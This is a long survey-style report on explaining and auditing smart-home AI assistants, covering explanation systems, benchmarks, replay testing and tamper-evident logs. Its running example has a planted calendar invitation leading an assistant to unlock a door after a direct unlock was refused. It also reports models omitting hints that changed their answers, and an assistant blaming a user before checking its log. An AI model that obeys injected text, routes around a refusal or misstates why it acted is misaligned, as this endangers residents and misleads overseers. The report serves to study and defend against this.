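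A language model can turn a long chain into a readable sentence. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) limits the model to this job. Another program first selects the most important sensor events, and the model then describes them from the resident's point of view, with instructions to use only the facts it was given. This gives the model less opportunity to invent things, but if the other program drops the calendar entry as unimportant, the sentence will omit it with no sign that anything is missing. Models have a harder task when they must find the cause themselves. In *SmartBench* (2026), most models explained fewer than 70% of smart-home anomalies acceptably. The assistant should therefore let residents open the entries behind a summary.

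Asking the model that acted is the easiest method to build, and it works even without a log. The model may answer from the relevant conversation if it is still in its input, or it may produce a plausible story. TechRadar's *‘Maybe you’re developing a case of selective hearing’* reports a Reddit user's complaint that Alexa+ turned on a lamp unasked. When the user objected, Alexa+ said the user had requested it and added a remark about selective memory. The user then asked it to play back the request, and it said it could see no recent voice commands in its activity log.

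This is one user's account, and it doesn't establish what turned on the lamp. But the assistant evidently could consult a log and did so only after it had blamed the user. Checking the log first would have avoided the argument. A more basic reason to doubt an assistant's explanation of itself is that it doesn't reveal how the underlying model works. Amazon Science's *Alexa enters the “age of self”* calls most machine learning models black boxes even to their creators.

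### How SmartEx finds the cause

*SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) combines a search of the log with answers tailored to the person asking. The program runs alongside Home Assistant and explains rule-based actions, not those chosen by a language model. The researchers tested it in their own laboratory, and their example is set in an office kitchen. Bob has set a rule that mutes the television if it is playing during a meeting in a nearby room. Alice tries to play music at lunch, but the television keeps muting itself. Another time, it mutes itself while Dana, a visitor, is waiting alone in the kitchen.

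SmartEx first identifies which event to explain. A user can ask "What just happened?" aloud to hear about the latest action, or pick a device by scanning a tag or using a dashboard. In this example, the chosen event, *e*, is the muting of the television.

The program then takes the list of rules and the log of the last *m* minutes, where *m* is adjustable. It keeps the rules that include *e* among their actions and looks for a rule *r* that passes two tests:

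- for every action *a* of *r*, the log contains *a*, and time(*a*) = time(*e*)
- the preconditions of *r* were true at time(*e*)

For instance, if Bob's rule also dimmed the lights, it would fail the test on a day when the lights stayed bright. The search returns the matching rule with its preconditions and actions, or nothing if none matches.

This search would miss the match at the front door if it required equal times, because in the log entry constructed earlier the routine started at 02:14:07 and the lock reported back at 02:14:09. SmartEx also assumes that no two rules duplicate or contradict each other, which is optimistic for a home where several people have added routines over the years.

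More seriously, the search covers only rules, although Sadeghi and colleagues point out that a direct command or a remote control could also mute a television. Suppose one routine unlocks the door when a resident's phone is nearby. At 02:14 every phone is in the house, so the condition is true, and the search could attribute the unlocking to this routine when the calendar entry caused it. Home Assistant's Activity panel now shows causes, so there is less need to infer them.

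### How SmartEx chooses what to tell

Once it has a cause, SmartEx chooses among four views, from most to least detailed:

| View | What the user learns |
|---|---|
| Full | The rule, who set it and the facts that triggered it |
| Fact | The facts that triggered the rule |
| Rule | The rule itself |
| Simplified | That a certain person's rule ran |

The choice depends on four things about the user, which the program considers in a fixed order. It looks at what the user is doing (on a break, working or in a meeting), how often the user has met this event in the last three months, how technical the user is, and whether the user is the rule's owner, a co-worker or a guest. Each has a set of suitable views, *S*ᵢ. The program starts with *V*₀, the set of all four views, and narrows it down:

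*V*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *S*ᵢ if any view remains, and otherwise *V*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ₋₁.

The system picks the most detailed view still available to the user and fills in a sentence template. For example, a user on a break may see any view, but one asking about the same event for the second time may see only the fact or rule view. In the second case, the user gets the fact view unless their technical level or role narrows the choice further.

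For the muted television, the paper reports these answers:

| Person | View | Answer in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, who set the rule | Fact | There is a meeting in room 1 and the television is playing |
| Alice, a co-worker | Full | Bob's rule mutes the television during meetings, and there is one now |
| Dana, a guest | Simplified | Bob set up a rule and it has just run |

The answer Dana receives doesn't follow from the procedure as printed. All three people in the example are on a break and asking for the first time. A first-time question allows only the full and fact views, but a guest should get the simplified view. No view satisfies both rules, so the program would ignore Dana's status as a guest and give her more detail than the example does. The paper calls its printed settings a simplified representation, so the actual program may behave differently.

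The order of the checks still matters in a home. Because the user's role comes last, a preference about length or detail overrides a restriction meant to protect privacy whenever the two conflict. Checking the role first would limit Dana to the simplified view, despite the preference for detail.

### What a partial answer protects and hides

Dana's answer leaves out the meeting, which may be confidential, but it names Bob. In a home, the name is often the more sensitive part. Suppose a routine unlocked the door at 02:14 because the teenager's phone came near, and the lodger asks about it in the morning. "A routine unlocked the door" is true and keeps the teenager's movements private. But the lodger may conclude that the routine runs every night at that time, start bolting the door, and so lock the teenager out the next time.

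The same sentence would also be true in the calendar case, but it would hide from the lodger that an outsider got the door open. The view should therefore depend on the cause as well as on who is asking. Everyone who sleeps in the house needs to know whether the cause came from inside or outside the household, even if they don't need a name. Leaving out the name protects privacy less in a small household, because if only two people live there, "someone who lives here came home" identifies the other one.

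The assistant could add "some details are hidden" so that the lodger doesn't mistake a partial answer for a complete one. But if it did so only when a resident came home late, the notice would reveal the late arrival. The assistant would have to use the same wording for every event of that kind, whatever the cause.

A household also has to settle who decides what to hide. In the office, Bob prefers not to give Dana the details. If a controlling partner could set the same preference at home, the survivor in Stephenson and colleagues' thermostat case would hear only "A routine changed the temperature." The assistant can't easily tell this partner from the teenager, since both want to hide what they did from someone else in the house. It could keep the full chain in the log for disputes and give the short answer day to day, but then the household has to store more information than the answers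 require.

### What users make of explanations

Well before language models controlled homes, Lim and Dey sorted users' questions about intelligent systems into types including "why", "why not" and "what if". In 2009, they and Avrahami reported that "why" and "why not" explanations make context-aware systems, which adapt to their surroundings, easier to understand. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, cite this work among the evidence that explanations can limit the loss of trust when a system does something unexpected.

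A "why not" question at home might be "Why didn't the door lock itself at 23:00?" To answer it, the assistant needs a record of the routine's conditions and which of them failed, even though the routine took no action.

*Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) studied software that infers from sensors what a person is doing. If the lights go out while someone is watching television, the software may infer that they are asleep, and they may ask, "why did you think I was sleeping?" The paper compared four ways of generating an answer, using sensor data from a real home. The best was based on SHAP, which estimates how much each sensor reading contributed to the result, and produced accurate explanations 92% of the time.

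Das and colleagues then asked ordinary users to judge the explanations in a scenario where a caregiver remotely monitors an older person who lives alone. In 84% of the sampled scenarios, users preferred a sentence of explanation to a bare label such as "sleeping". Some kinds of explanation raised users' confidence in the software and others lowered it. This part of the study controlled for the accuracy of the explanations, so false explanations alone can't account for the drop in confidence. Lower confidence may even be useful, because such software makes mistakes. Das and colleagues cite an earlier system that mistook 13% of work activities for relaxing.

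The result supports giving reasons, but the readers in this scenario were not the people the sensors recorded. A caregiver may welcome a sentence about which rooms someone visited during the night, but that person may prefer the label.

Trapp and colleagues tested a different kind of answer, the counterfactual explanation, which tells users what would have led to the outcome they expected. For a locked meeting room, the causal explanation was that it was before 8:30, and the counterfactual was that the door would be open if it were 8:30 or later. Their program looks for the smallest change that would have produced the expected outcome. It prefers changes the user can control and rejects any explanation that needs more than three changes.

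One study interviewed 17 participants, recruited through personal contacts, for about 15 minutes each. The participants saw six confusing scenes in homes and offices and ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. Neither kind of explanation was the favorite overall, and receiving none was generally the least popular choice.

| Average rating | Causal | Counterfactual |
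|---|---|---|
| Clarity of language | 4.24 | 2.94 |
| Usefulness of content | 3.53 | 3.65 |

The difference in usefulness is tiny for a study of 17 people, but participants also tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change what the system did. For example, someone who finds the door open at 02:14 may first want to hear "Mia's phone came near." The next morning, "The door would have stayed locked if 'Welcome home' had been switched off" is more useful.

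Counterfactual explanations can also be unhelpful or wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Alice finds the lamp on in a room she wanted dark, and the program's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. That doesn't help someone who wants to sit there. It also doesn't fit the priorities printed with the example. Two active rules, with priorities 2 and 4, turn the lamp on, and the rule that turns it off in an empty room has priority 3. Whether 1 is the highest priority or the lowest, one of the "on" rules outranks the "off" rule, so the lamp would stay on. This may be a printing error, but a resident would have no way to notice a similar one.

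The researchers told participants that every explanation was correct, so the study measured which answers people liked. It didn't test whether they could spot a bad one or prevent the problem next time.

Larger studies are under way. Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues (2026), in *V-SHiNE*, built a simulated home that runs in a web browser and used it to compare fixed and context-aware explanations with 159 participants. They left the results for a separate paper, then under review. Participants can receive explanations automatically, on request or in a chat. In one scene they can't turn off a heater, and the first answer is that the room is below 15°C. If they ask again, they learn that the window is open and it is cold outside. The first answer is correct, but only the second shows the resident what they could change, which is an argument for allowing follow-up questions.

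A study of household assistants would also need a comparison group that gets no explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of trust in autonomous software, includes such a group and surveys all participants after each scenario on how much they trust the system. In the front door example, researchers could also ask both groups which setting they would change to stop the same thing from happening again.

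### Different explanations for different people

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, defines levels of transparency that testers can measure in autonomous systems in general. The standard doesn't advise designers on how to reach those levels. IEEE describes it as an "umbrella" from which others can develop standards for particular fields.

Each group of people who need to understand the system has its own set of levels. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft standard, names five groups, and the table suggests what each might need after the unlocking.

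| Group in the standard | Example in a home | Possible need |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Residents | A short answer when they ask |
| General public and bystanders | A visitor | To know that an assistant controls the door |
| Safety certification agencies | A testing laboratory | Technical details of how the assistant chooses actions |
| Incident investigators | An insurer's expert after a burglary | The full chain of events |
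| Lawyers and expert witnesses | A survivor's attorney | Evidence that ties an action to a person |

For users, the idea is close to Amazon's command. In an example from Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2*, the user of a care robot should be able to ask "why did you just do that?" and get an intelligible reply. Investigators need more, and IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes the simple event recorders in driverless cars for showing investigators what went wrong but not why.

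Because each group has its own levels, a household assistant could do well for residents and badly for investigators. For example, if a supplier gave a resident a clear one-sentence explanation about the door and then deleted the log entries behind it, the resident would be satisfied. But if the household discovered a theft a week later, the insurer's expert would have only that sentence to examine.

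## Are the explanations accurate, and how can that be checked?

An expert who has only the assistant's explanation about the door must decide how much to believe it. The expert could judge it by whether it persuades the resident, whether it agrees with the audit log, or whether it names what actually caused the action. The explanation is accurate only if it meets the third standard, and research papers call this kind of accuracy faithfulness.

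An explanation can meet one standard and fail the next. In the calendar case, an outsider's invitation led the assistant to run the "Welcome home" routine. Suppose the log also shows that resident A's phone was at home. The assistant could give any of these answers in the morning:

| Answer | Persuades? | Agrees with the log? | Names the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You asked me to let you in." | Probably | No | No |
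| "Your phone was at home, so I ran 'Welcome home'." | Probably | Yes | No |
| "An invitation in your calendar told me to open the door." | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

A resident who remembers coming in late might believe that they had asked for the routine, but the log contains no such request. The log supports the answer about the phone, since the phone was at home and the routine ran. But the phone had been there all evening, and in this example the model would have run the routine even if the phone had been elsewhere. The accurate answer sounds the most far-fetched, and the log supports it only because the harness saved the calendar text.

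### How well models explain faults in a home

*SmartBench*, from March 2026, tested models' explanations of anomalies in smart-home data. It planted faults in records of normal homes, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time, so the cause of each one was known. The explanation test used a sample of 200 anomalies. Half were visible in a single snapshot of the home, and the other half only made sense in the context of earlier events. GPT-5-mini compared each model's explanation with one written by a person and scored the match from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as valid.

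Most models scored below 70%, while the best two, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 74% and 72% on the snapshots. Where context mattered, the best model averaged only 3.19 points.

The models also had trouble naming the devices at fault. The benchmark scores each response by dividing the number of devices that appear in both the model's answer and the correct answer by the number that appear in either. If the heater and the air conditioner are at fault and a model names the heater and a lamp, it scores one third. The best average score was 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for sequences of events.

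These figures need some caution because GPT-5-mini was itself one of the 13 models in the benchmark, and none of the models is newer than 2025. More importantly, the models were explaining what had gone wrong in a home, not why they themselves had acted. The results are relevant to an assistant that reads a log to find out why a door opened, but they don't show whether a model that opened the door would give its real reason.

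### Whether models state their real reasons

Researchers usually test this with planted hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. The invitation in the calendar is much like the hint, since it is also text that changes what the model does.

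In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extended the experiment to 12 models with open weights. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't clearly more likely to acknowledge hints.

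The 25% and 70% figures can't be compared directly as a change over one year. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments and went from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes that increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The measured rate also depends on the judge. When Young replaced the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for hints that appealed to an expert's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%.

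The most useful result for a household comes from a rougher count based on keywords, in which the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their answers to the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A resident who hears only the spoken answer may therefore miss a cause that appears in the reasoning, which is an argument for displays like Home Assistant's "Show Details".

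Models may also acknowledge suspicious influences more often than harmless ones. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If household assistants behave the same way, one might mention a strange invitation but omit a saved preference that led it to turn down the heating.

Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without, which is a weakness because models can change their answers by chance. Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this variation and not treat a single run as definitive. It adds that asking a model to explain itself can change the decision, so an assistant that has to justify each unlocking may act a little differently from one that doesn't.

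*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. Its premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The researchers gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted the original model's answer for a second patient who differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

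If *a*₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and *a*₁ the accuracy with it, the gain is

*G* = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the explanation would remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models' explanations produced gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 points, but it appeared in all five families of models, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

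Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue towards four men to spare four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, its answer was to swerve. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance when safety is at stake. A resident asking about an open door at 02:14 needs to know whether the specific explanation they receive is right.

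### Matching each claim to a log entry

The easiest check is to split the explanation into claims and look for each one in the log. "Your phone was at home, so I ran 'Welcome home'" makes three claims: that the phone was at home, that the routine ran, and that the first caused the second. A program can confirm the first two from the log. It can also flag "You asked me to let you in" if the log contains no request before the door was unlocked, provided such a request would have been logged.

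Explanations are much easier to check if the assistant puts its claims in fixed fields. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared the move each model announced with the one it made. When a program searched Claude Haiku 4.5's free text for the announced move, 26.4% of the model's moves seemed to contradict it. The figure fell to 0.7% when the model had to write its decision on a labelled line. Most of the apparent contradictions were search errors, because a model may mention several moves before settling on one. A household assistant could likewise fill in fields for the device, the time, the requester and the trigger, and build its spoken explanation from them.

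An explanation can pass this check and still be wrong. In 13.9% of decisions in the same experiment, Haiku stated the correct rule and plausible odds, then announced a move that didn't follow from them. The rate was 6.8% when the instructions told it to apply the rule mechanically. If an assistant says it followed the household's rule about confirmations, the checker has to find the rule in the log and also work out what the rule required that night.

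No log entry can confirm the word "so" in the explanation about the phone. Nor does matching show that the log itself is true.

### Running the night again

Counterfactual replay tests the causal claim directly. The tester restores everything the model had in front of it before it acted, connects it to a simulated lock, and lets it choose again several times. The tester then removes the suspected cause, changes nothing else, and repeats the runs. If *p*₁ is the share of runs in which the door unlocks with the cause present and *p*₀ the share without it, the effect of the cause is

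Δ = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

With invented numbers, a replay of the calendar case might come out in either of these ways:

| Unlocks with the invitation | Unlocks without it | Δ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 runs | 18 of 20 runs | 0.05 | The invitation made little or no difference |
| 19 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 runs | 0.90 | The invitation made most of the difference |

In the top row, an explanation that gave the invitation as the cause would probably be wrong, even if the log showed that the model had read it. A difference of one run in 20 could easily be chance. Distinguishing a difference of 0.05 from chance would take more than 200 runs of each kind, whereas 20 are plenty for a difference of 0.90.

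The runs with the invitation still in place are needed, even though the door is known to have opened, because a model can choose differently on a second try. Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated online shop's back office where agents handled refunds and recalls. They restored each run exactly, checked that every recorded result came out the same, and then let the agent repeat its own action and continue. They kept a run only if at least four of five repeats ended as the original had. Of 143 runs, 40 failed this test, so for more than a quarter of them, a single replay would have been poor evidence.

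Some methods skip this control. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run with several alternatives and counts the step as a cause of the failure if any of them leads to success. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding on a second try regardless of what is changed. With five alternatives, each run once, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds and the method wrongly identifies a harmless step as a cause.

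What the tester changes also matters. *ReplayRCA* tested whether 13 models could find the decisive mistake in 62 failed runs and correct it with one new action. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. Canale and Soulis point out that a correction can work without identifying the original cause. In the front door example, asking for confirmation would have kept the door locked whether the command came from the invitation or from a film. To test the explanation, the tester has to change the cause it names. Replacing the invitation with a harmless entry, such as a dentist's appointment, is better than deleting it because the number of calendar entries stays the same.

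*Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses this kind of narrow change on agents that search for documents. It removes one document from a list of ten, keeps everything before that point the same, and lets the agent continue. A tester could check the next day's appointments in the same way. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies the idea to explanations. It splits an explanation into claims. To test a claim that some feature was decisive, it changes that feature and marks the claim as refuted if the action stays the same. If the action changes as predicted, the claim is only "corroborated", since another cause may also have mattered.

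Replay can also show when the model settled on opening the door. In *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), an agent reads a message with a hidden instruction and issues a refund it shouldn't. Shah argues that the step to blame is the one before the refund command, when the agent decided to issue it. His method reruns the agent's decision at each step to find the last step where doing so still changes the outcome. For the door, the tester could rerun the model several times from just after the harness refused the direct command. If the door stayed locked in half of those runs, the invitation had not yet determined the outcome, and the model's response to the refusal was part of the cause.

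### When either of two causes would have been enough

Suppose the calendar held two invitations, A and B, each telling the assistant to open the door. The numbers are again invented:

| Invitations in the calendar | Door unlocks |
|---|---|
| A and B | 19 of 20 runs |
| B only | 19 of 20 runs |
| A only | 19 of 20 runs |
| Neither | 1 of 20 runs |

If either A or B is removed, the other still opens the door, so both get a Δ of 0. A tester who removed one cause at a time would conclude that neither caused the door to open. A small Δ can therefore mean either that the suspected cause was irrelevant or that something else would have had the same effect without it.

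The opposite error occurs when the door opens only if two things happen together. Shah shows that removing either one keeps the door closed, so each looks fully responsible and their effects add up to about twice the true total.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among partners, deals with both problems. It adds the causes in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes when added. The two invitations can be added in two orders. If A is added first, it raises the share of unlockings from 0.05 to 0.95, a difference of 0.90. If A is added second, it makes no difference. Its value is therefore (0.90 + 0) / 2 = 0.45. B's value is the same, so together they account for the full 0.90. Shah tested the method on an artificial case in which a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about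 0 to a third, irrelevant step.

Testing every combination of suspected causes takes many runs. Ten causes can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, so running each combination 20 times would take 20,480 runs. Shah's method saves time by sampling orders at random. For a household, it would often be enough to remove all text from outsiders at once. If the door then stays locked, the cause came from outside, which may be all the household needs to know. To narrow down the cause, the tester can put the texts back in groups until the door opens again.

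### What replay needs from the log

Without the right data, a tester can only replay a situation that resembles the one at 02:14.

| Logged data | Why replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Full text given to the model, marked by source | To restore the input and change one invitation without touching the rest |
| Standing instructions and descriptions of the tools | The model chose its action from these |
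| Versions of the model and harness, with their settings | Another version may choose differently |
| Result of every tool call, including refusals | The model ran the routine after a refusal |
| State of the devices, and the time | The simulated home has to respond as the real one did |
| Saved memories | An instruction from months earlier may have been the cause |

The log entry proposed earlier for the 02:14 unlocking covers most of this, but the minimum in ETSI's draft standard leaves out the text given to the model. Even a complete log doesn't help if the supplier has withdrawn the model, because testing its successor would show only what the successor does. Suppliers would therefore have to keep old versions available for at least as long as they expect people to ask questions.

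Replaying a request on the same model may not reproduce the original action. Shah notes that models on shared servers can vary even with randomness set to zero, because of how the servers group and process requests, so he reports how often a replay matches the original. A model running alone on a local computer did repeat itself exactly when it used a fixed seed, the number that starts its random choices. A household that runs its own model could therefore replay an action more reliably than one that uses a cloud service. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) reuses the random numbers from the original run while changing the user's request. This comes closer to showing what would have happened on that occasion, rather than what usually happens, but it only works if someone recorded those numbers.

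The test must simulate the tools too, or 40 runs could open the real door nearly 40 times. Shah's method does not yet cover real tools with side effects. According to *From Features to Actions* (2026), agent systems rarely have built-in checks of this kind.

### Asking people to predict the next action

A resident who understands the real cause should be able to predict what the assistant will do next time. After the resident hears the explanation, a tester could ask questions such as "Would the door have opened if your phone had been switched off?", then run that case and compare the result with the resident's answer. If the explanation gave the phone as the cause but the real cause was the invitation, the resident will predict that the door stays locked, and it will open.

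In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 people predict its answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation included a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

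The study is small and GPT-4 is an old model, but households should still worry about explanations that make people much surer and hardly any better informed. Such an explanation could lead a parent to blame a teenager more confidently without any more evidence. The finding also means that satisfaction surveys can't show whether explanations are accurate.

Mayne and colleagues found larger benefits, but their predictors were language models, which may be poor substitutes for people. In Hong and Roth's study, a model acting as predictor agreed with the human participants only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. A test of household explanations should therefore use residents as the predictors, including some who didn't set up the system.

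### Planting known causes in a test home

All of these checks need cases in which the tester already knows the correct explanation, and a test home can supply them. The tester puts an instruction in the calendar, plays a line from a film or saves a misleading preference, waits for the assistant to act, and asks it why. The planted-hint experiment does the same with multiple-choice questions.

The simulator behind *SMH-Bench* would be a reasonable place to start testing explanations. Its largest home has 31 rooms and 135 devices. Its tasks can include earlier conversations and stored preferences, where a tester could hide a cause of the assistant's behaviour. The benchmark scores actions and answers about the home, but not the assistant's explanations of its own behaviour, so someone would have to add those.

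After planting an instruction, the tester should confirm by replay that it caused the action before marking the explanation, because the assistant might have opened the door anyway. The home should also contain decoys, such as a phone near the door or a routine that could have run but didn't. Without them, an assistant could score well by naming the only unusual thing in its input. Published tests of methods for tracing an agent's reasons are still small. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), which traces actions to an agent's memory or to the results of its tools, used eight constructed runs.

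How testers mark the answers can also distort the result. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of older benchmarks in which people or models had labelled the decisive mistake. Always blaming the last step would have been right 67% to 96% of the time. In their own benchmark, forcing a strong model to correct the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. In a home, an assistant asked what started the "Welcome home" routine might answer that the routine unlocked the door. That answer describes the last step accurately, but it should earn no credit because it doesn't explain what started the routine.

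### What would settle the matter for products in use

No test of this kind appears to have been published for Alexa+, Gemini for Home or any other household assistant. The experiments on stated reasons used exam questions, medical records, moral dilemmas and card games. They give good reason to doubt a model's unsupported account of itself, but they don't show how often an assistant would be wrong about why it opened a door.

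A convincing test would use the products as sold, with their usual spoken explanations, and cover every kind of cause that can lead an assistant to open a door: a request, a routine, a television, a calendar entry and a saved memory. Testers would confirm each cause by replay and separately count how often the assistant named the right cause, named a wrong one, or said it didn't know. Wrongly blaming a resident should count as the worst error. If an assistant named no wrong cause in 300 independent trials, testers could be about 95% confident that it would do so in less than 1% of such cases.

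A test home alone wouldn't be enough, because Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models had recognised a test. Suppliers could also replay a random sample of real actions, chosen by outside researchers, from households that agreed to it. Suppliers already have the models and, for cloud assistants, handle the text those models receive. They would need to repeat the test whenever they changed the model, since Young found differences of 12 to 24 points even between models from the same family.

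## Can a record be trusted when only the assistant's maker writes it?

Matching an explanation to the log and replaying the night both depend on the log being accurate. In most homes, the only detailed log comes from the company that supplies the assistant, and that company may be at fault when the front door opens at 02:14. Engineers have a well-established way to show that nobody has changed a log since the harness wrote it, but it is much harder to show that the log was accurate when written.

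### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log makes changes to its entries detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

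The prototype log that Ojewale and colleagues built links its entries in three steps:

1. The program takes the hash of the previous entry, or a fixed starting value if there is no previous entry.
2. It joins that hash to the text of the new entry and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It stores both hashes with the new entry.

If *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

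*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ joined to *e*ᵢ).

To check the log, another program starts at the first entry, recomputes every hash and reports the first one that doesn't match.

Suppose someone changes the middle entry below to "Direct unlock refused, then resident A confirmed by phone". The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Original entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
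|---|---|---|
| 02:14:03, calendar read | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 02:14:05, direct unlock refused, no confirmation | b40a | 19d7 |
| 02:14:07, routine "Welcome home" run | e852 | 5f36 |

The check fails at the second entry. The third hash depends on the second, so it changes too, even though the third entry is the same. A forger therefore has to replace every later hash as well. Anyone who controls the log can do this in a fraction of a second, and the new chain, which ends in 5f36, will pass the check. Only someone who had kept a copy of the original hash, e852, would notice.

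For this reason, the latest hash has to be stored somewhere the log's owner can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, gives operators the current hash so they can save it in outside storage that accepts only additions. The maker can also sign the hash with a secret key, which stops outsiders from forging the log, but the maker can still rewrite the log and sign it again.

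In a simple hash chain, the newest entry is the easiest to change undetected because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested such a chain by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain exposed the change at every position except the last. In a quiet house, the unlocking at 02:14 might be the last entry until morning. Their full system groups entries into batches and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain. It exposed every change and also detected when an operator kept two versions of the same log.

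The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events in batches of 100. At the 600 entries a day estimated earlier, a household would pay about $5 a year. But each batch would take four hours to fill, and until then anyone who took over the computer could rewrite it. Batches of ten would cut the wait to 24 minutes but raise the cost to about $50 a year. These figures come mostly from simulated agents on one computer, and blockchain fees vary.

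Tamper evidence also complicates deletion. *aiAuthZ* can erase the contents of an old entry without breaking the chain, because the chain covers only a hash of the contents. However, the emptied entry stays, and the system adds another to record the erasure. So a controlling partner could still see that someone had hidden something, as with the deletion markers discussed earlier.

### An unchanged record can still be wrong

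Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbells and cameras, already offers customers a seal of this kind. Every video downloaded since December 2025 carries one, and trimming the clip or adjusting its brightness breaks it, according to Engadget's *Ring can now verify if a video has been altered*. Ring (2026) compares it to the seal on a medicine bottle. Like that seal, it doesn't show that the contents were right when the company sealed them.

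A maker's record can be wrong without any tampering. In July 2025, Ring customers found unfamiliar devices in their accounts, apparently logged in on 28 May. Malwarebytes' *“Ring cameras hacked”?* (2025) reports that Ring said an update to its own systems had made the wrong dates appear and that it had no reason to suspect unauthorised access. Android Authority reported that some users insisted the devices had never been theirs. Ring's explanation may well be right, but its customers had no other record to check it against.

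### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents, not household assistants, to test how far people can trust a record that only the harness writes. Five harnesses worked on 14 programming tasks for at most seven minutes each, and the researchers repeated the runs with models from three companies.

The study first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log that only accepts additions, but the framework's own software writes it. The other thirteen keep no audit record of this kind at all. A language model made these judgments and had to quote the code for each one. A model from another company also found no framework that passed, although no person rechecked this particular result.

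The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness's own hash check passed all 28 records because the harness had computed the hashes from the false text.

They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent three together, the harness rejected them, prompted the model for one, and saved neither the original reply nor the rejection. Calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one company's model. A household harness with the same fault would omit the rejected attempt to unlock the door from its log.

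### What readers noticed

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can spot a false record from its contents. They changed one place in each of 115 records, then asked three models and a panel of people which records had been altered and what fault the coding agent had been trying to fix.

| Reader | Named the fault | Noticed altered records | Flagged clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
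| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 | 37% | 10% |

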